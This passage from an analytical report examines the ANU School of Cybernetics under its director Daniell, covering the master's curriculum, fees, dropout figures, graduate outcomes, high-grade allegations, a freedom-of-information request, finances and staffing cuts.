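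This only partly supports the critics who see a drift away from engineering. Building Cyber-Physical Systems kept its name and still makes up half the degree. According to ANU, construction projects counted for 45 per cent of its mark in 2022, and the indicative figure for 2026 is the same.

In 2021, a year's study cost domestic students $35,180 and international students $46,910, in Australian dollars. The figures for 2027 are $39,925 and $57,640, increases of 13 and 23 per cent before adjusting for inflation. The domestic figure is probably too low, because it has not changed since the 2026 pack, and in 2026 ANU was already charging domestic students $11,040 for 12 units. At that rate the full degree costs $44,160, or 26 per cent more than in 2021.

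Many Australians have paid less than this because the government subsidises some university places. The 2026 edition of the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics* reported that most, if not all, domestic students in earlier cohorts had subsidised places. The 2027 edition does not mention subsidised places.

### Daniell's ideas in the curriculum

Several features of the degree resemble participatory governance, which Daniell researched before she joined the institute. Her influence on one of these features is documented, but her influence on the others has to be inferred.

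The documented case is the teaching of facilitation, which means bringing people together and helping them reach decisions. The white paper lists convening and "deep listening" among the skills the master's teaches, and cites Daniell's book on participatory water management on this point. It also cites her 2021 talk about three years of prototyping the program for the cybernetic ideas, including facilitation, that staff and partners built into the degree.

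The mixed cohort probably reflects Daniell's work in participatory water planning, but this is an inference. Organisers of participatory planning have to decide who will take part, much as a selection panel does when it puts together a cohort. The John Monash Foundation also reports Daniell's view that changing the world will require people to get better at working with those who are different from themselves. But Bell, an anthropologist, wanted a new field that included many disciplines, and she could easily have decided on a mixed cohort without Daniell.

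The link is weaker for the exercise on pasts and futures. Water planners often use scenarios to help people with conflicting interests discuss a river, so Daniell would have known the method well. But it is also common in the technology industry, where Bell used to work, and the white paper compares the degree to corporate programs that use science fiction to design products.

The degree most closely resembles Daniell's work on water in how students help to revise it. They are the people most affected by the degree, and they contribute to the research that staff use to change it. The connection is again an inference, because none of the published accounts attributes the arrangement to her water work. The students' participation is also fairly modest, close to consultation, a middle rung on Arnstein's ladder. They report what worked and suggest improvements, but the staff decide what to teach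 and the university sets the fees.

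## Judging the school's results

Student feedback helped Daniell's team improve the degree, but it isn't enough to show whether the whole project has worked. If it has, graduates should be practising the discipline, other people should be using the school's research, and other universities should be taking up the field. Outsiders should also be able to trust the school's marking, and ANU should be able to afford the school.

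The school publishes most of the favourable evidence and chooses which successes to mention. Most of the unfavourable evidence comes from internal data that a whistleblower leaked to the journalist Julie Hare, who reported it in The Hare Report in 2026. ANU's student newspaper, Woroni, covered some of the same complaints. It amended its article in January 2026 after ANU asked for a retraction, and apologised for giving too little context on scholarships, staffing ratios and appointments. Neither publication makes any allegation against Daniell personally.

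### What became of the students

According to The Hare Report, 121 people have enrolled in the master's since 2019 and 89 have graduated, which Hare calls a 30 per cent dropout rate. The other 32 are 26 per cent of enrolments, and most of them may not have dropped out. Hare also counts 15 students enrolled this semester and eight more who are active but not enrolled. The number who left without the degree could range from nine, if the 121 includes all 23 of these students, to 32, if it includes none of them. Nine would be 9 per cent of the 98 people whose studies are over.

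The lower figure is more likely, because a count of everyone who has enrolled since 2019 would normally include current students. Many of the 2025 students also stayed on for the longer Advanced degree, so some people without a master's are still working towards it.

The school seems to have had more trouble filling places than keeping students. It has filled about three-quarters of the 160 places that eight intakes of 20 would have provided. It may have lacked suitable applicants or preferred smaller groups.

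There is much less evidence on what graduates do next. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) mentions three. Jacob Choi appeared in a television series about migrants from the Asia-Pacific, Alison Kershaw won a science communication award, and Eryk Salvaggio wrote about the human side of AI literacy. Only Salvaggio's work has an obvious connection to the discipline, and three people chosen by the school can't represent all 89 graduates. A survey asking every graduate what job they do and whether they use what they learned would be far more informative and fairly cheap.

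The doctoral graduates are a better test. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) introduces Lorenn Ruster and Ned Cooper, who both took the master's first. Ruster, a former strategy consultant, started her PhD in 2021 and studied how entrepreneurial organisations can adopt responsible AI practices. Cooper, who had worked in technology infrastructure and human rights law, wrote about participation in machine learning research and development. He spent part of his PhD at Google, on projects that the school says informed methods and policy for speech and language technology. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, where he works on the design and governance of AI with a focus on mental health.

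Cooper's post is the strongest single piece of evidence for the training, because the university that hired him had no stake in the ANU project. His subject is also close to Daniell's, because he asks who takes part in decisions about machine learning, as she has long asked about rivers. Both theses concern how people and organisations develop AI, which fits the idea of a shared set of questions better than the idea of a new branch of engineering. Two doctorates in five years is a small number, but the first students began only in 2021, and the school says many others are close to finishing.

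### Research and adoption elsewhere

The school's most direct test of Daniell's ideas is in the Murray-Darling Basin, Australia's largest river system. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2024 Pause* (2024) announced that Hannah Feldman and Daniell would lead and co-lead new projects there on leadership and future models of governance, as part of the OneBasin CRC, a research partnership. The basin's water managers can adopt or ignore such a model, so it should be clear within a few years whether anyone used the research.

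Other projects mostly show that outside organisations want the school's staff involved. Google gave Ben Swift and Jess Herrington a grant to study people's long-term relationships with AI-generated images. In 2025, members of the school co-wrote a white paper on early warning systems for extreme weather with people from the World Economic Forum and the World Meteorological Organization. Daniell spoke at a World Economic Forum meeting about the year's top ten emerging technologies. Angie Abdilla, a professor at the school, was one of more than 100 contributors to the first International AI Safety Report.

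Woroni argues that the school produces little research, but it gives no count of publications, and a count would need to be compared with those of schools of similar size and age. The school's own list consists largely of events, appearances and collaborations, so it doesn't refute the charge. Evidence that the school's work is being used would be, for example, a weather-warning system changed because of it, or an AI company that altered a product after reading Ruster's thesis.

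The ANU School of Cybernetics' *AFR AI Awards Finalist* (2025) describes the degree as "the world's only Master of Applied Cybernetics". The school means this as praise, but it also shows that no other university had copied the degree, at least under that name, six years after it began. Other universities may teach much of the same material in courses on responsible AI or systems design, so counting only degrees with that name probably understates interest in the subject. Students from Hong Kong Baptist University visited the school in 2026, which is a sign of interest, though a visit falls short of adopting the degree.

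### Short courses and workshops under Daniell

Teaching outside the degree has grown more clearly than anything else during Daniell's time as director. In 2025 hundreds of people, many of them public servants, took the school's short professional courses. By mid-2025, the school said its professional training had reached more than 1,000 people, including members of parliament. The school also began teaching undergraduates through six short units in an interdisciplinary ANU program.

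A hands-on workshop called My First LLM shows people how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work. Teachers, high school students, public servants and visitors to the SXSW Sydney festival took part in 2025. In 2026 the school ran "unplugged" versions, including one for political scientists, which explain programming and language models without a computer.

This work only partly fits Daniell's aim of moving from explaining cybernetics to using it, since a workshop on language models is still an explanation. But it reaches far more people than the master's can, as she and her co-authors wanted. A public servant who understands why a chatbot can invent a reference is less likely to include an invented one in a ministerial briefing.

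Attendance figures don't measure whether that happens. The school could ask participants, before the workshop and again three months later, to explain how a model produces its next word. For the executive courses, it could find out whether organisations changed how they buy or check AI systems. Without such results, the total of 1,000 participants is weak evidence that people learned something, though it is good evidence of demand.

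### High grades and a favourable review

Between 2019 and 2024, 91 per cent of the grades the school awarded were high distinctions, 7 per cent were distinctions and 2 per cent were credits. Nobody failed or received a bare pass. *Woroni* took these figures from Hare's earlier reporting in the *Australian Financial Review*. Hare also found that all 16 students in the first cohort received high distinctions.

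ANU replied that small cohorts like these "often have higher grades". This explanation has some merit, because the school chooses its students carefully, most arrive with good academic records, and they get far more of their teachers' time than most students do. Struggling students may also have withdrawn before failing. But small class size alone makes average grades vary more from year to year, both up and down. At its average intake, the school would have taught about 90 students over those six years, too many for luck to explain the pattern.

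Grades this uniform are of little use for telling students apart. On ANU's seven-point scale, a high distinction counts as 7, a distinction as 6 and a credit as 5, so the school's average is about 6.9. The old rule that PhD applicants needed an average of at least 6 would have excluded hardly anyone.

The high marks could be legitimate. In a degree built around prototypes, teachers might let students revise their work until it is very good and then mark the final version. External examiners could check this by re-marking a sample. Hare's whistleblower also claims to have evidence that someone changed marks months after the school posted them. Universities sometimes change posted marks for ordinary reasons, such as appeals or late work, and Hare does not report how many marks changed or in which direction.

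Daniell convened the degree for the first four of the six years and directed the school for most of the sixth. She held neither post in 2023. As convenor she was responsible for how the degree ran, so it is fair to ask her about the grades, but the grades are not evidence of misconduct by her or anyone else.

The whistleblower took the grades to ANU's academic board in 2025. It is still unclear what the board did about them. That August, Fenwicke, who edits the local news outlet Region Canberra, made a freedom-of-information request for the board's communications and for figures on staff, students and scholarships (*Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*, 2025). ANU found about 2,500 pages that might be relevant. In October it sent her a notice of charges, which she did not answer.

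In November, ANU's information officer wrote that the university intended to refuse the request as an unreasonable use of its resources. Christensen (2025) estimated in *Freedom Of Information Request 202500201* that checking the pages would take at least 480 hours, at five minutes a page. At that rate, 2,500 pages would take 208 hours, which is less than half his estimate but still more than five weeks of full-time work. He invited Fenwicke to narrow the request. When she didn't reply within 14 days, ANU treated it as withdrawn and released no documents. It is hard to call this a cover-up when Fenwicke didn't reply, but ANU could have released the basic numbers voluntarily.

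The best evidence in the degree's favour dates from the same year, when the ANU School of Cybernetics announced that the master's had passed "a thorough review" and won reaccreditation for another five years. According to review notes that the school quoted, the course was "absolutely exemplary" and more universities "ought to be teaching this".

The reaccreditation is some evidence of the degree's quality, because a review could have ended the degree or demanded changes. The praise is weaker evidence, because the school selected the quotations and did not name their sources, and Australian universities accredit their own degrees. It is also unclear whether the reviewers saw the distribution of grades and read any students' work. If they did both and still called the course exemplary, that would answer much of the complaint about marking.

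### What the school costs

The leaked financial figures are for 2023, when Bell was still director. They list the whole school's revenue from fees, philanthropy and research as A$258,000 and its costs as about A$7 million. The Hare Report also gives a cost of A$237,000 for each of 28.2 full-time equivalent students and a margin of minus 2,494 per cent. Both imply total costs of roughly A$6.7 million and a loss of about A$6.4 million, so the A$7 million is probably rounded up.

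The cost per student is a poor measure of what teaching costs because it includes all the school's spending, even on research and public events. If teaching took up 40 per cent of the budget, it would have cost about $95,000 per student, which is still high. The School of Computing spent $21,000 per student, also including research, but it can spread its costs over 1,700 students.

The revenue figure could be too low, because Hare's list of income does not mention government payments for subsidised places, which many of the domestic students had. But even if ANU received $20,000 for every student and left that money out of the total, the school would still have lost about $5.9 million.

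Higher fees wouldn't close the gap. Twenty students all paying the 2027 international fee would bring in $1.15 million, about a sixth of what the school cost in 2023. Short courses wouldn't easily close it either, because at the $2,310 price Woroni reports, the school would need to sell about 2,800 places a year. The designers considered a small cohort essential to the learning, but it therefore leaves the school dependent on money from elsewhere in the university.

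Scholarships make the finances even harder to judge. Woroni reports that most students received $34,000 tax-free, and that each member of the first cohort received $50,000, or $800,000 altogether. ANU told Hare that "industry and general revenue" generally pay for scholarships, but declined to say how many cybernetics students had them or what they were worth. Generous scholarships can help a nurse or a farmer leave work for a year, which a mixed cohort requires, but because of them nobody knows how many people would take the degree at full price.

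The college can afford the cybernetics school's loss if it believes it is building something valuable. A former senior academic told Hare that universities need profitable courses to support others that are strategically important, and that ANU sets budgets for colleges rather than schools. Computing, which is in the same college, made a surplus of about $24 million in 2023, and the cybernetics loss would have used up a little over a quarter of it.

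The School of Cybernetics' loss became much harder to defend once Bell, as vice-chancellor, set out to cut $250 million from the university's costs. The School of Music faced staff cuts and a redesign partly because it lost money, yet it lost $3 million, less than half as much as Cybernetics, and had 138 students, nearly five times as many. Daniell did not make the decisions that led to this difference. She took over Cybernetics after the 2023 accounts had closed, just before the cuts began to take effect.

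### Staffing after the cuts

Senator David Pocock asked ANU about hiring and promotions during the cost-cutting. In its answer, which Hare quotes, the university said cybernetics had made "the largest budget cut of the academic entities" in its college, including a fall of about 30 per cent in headcount. College staff also asked Woroni to point out that the school's budget had shrunk substantially.

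The leaked staff figures, in full-time equivalents, look rather different:

| | 2023 | September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics, academic | 18 | 22 | +4 |
| Cybernetics, professional | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Cybernetics, total | 38 | 30 | −21% |
| Computing, total | 113 | 91 | −19% |

Both accounts may be accurate. Losing several part-time staff lowers headcount more than full-time equivalents, which are based on hours. The accounts may also use different dates. But "largest" almost certainly means largest as a percentage, because computing lost 22 full-time equivalents and cybernetics lost eight. A 19 per cent cut to computing's $35 million in costs would also have been about as large as the entire cybernetics budget.

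ANU's answer also omits which kinds of staff were cut. Cybernetics lost more than half of its professional staff while gaining academics, whereas computing kept its 23 professional staff and lost about a quarter of its academics. Daniell led the school for most of this period. She may have chosen to protect teaching and research, but she did not have full control over the cuts. ANU's *Change Proposals and Consultation* (2025) lists her college among those that would decide how to meet their own financial goals without a formal restructuring plan. According to ANU's *FAQs*, the college would meet its 2025 targets through vacancy management, retirements and attrition. Savings made this way depend heavily on who happens to leave.

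The school has since started hiring again. ANU's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, offered a tenure-track post in emerging technology and social robotics. One of the goals in the advertisement is to "generate sustainable funding for ANU". The salary range is $124,638 to $189,967, which is between half and three-quarters of the school's revenue in 2023. Either the school's income has risen considerably since then, or ANU has decided to keep subsidising it.
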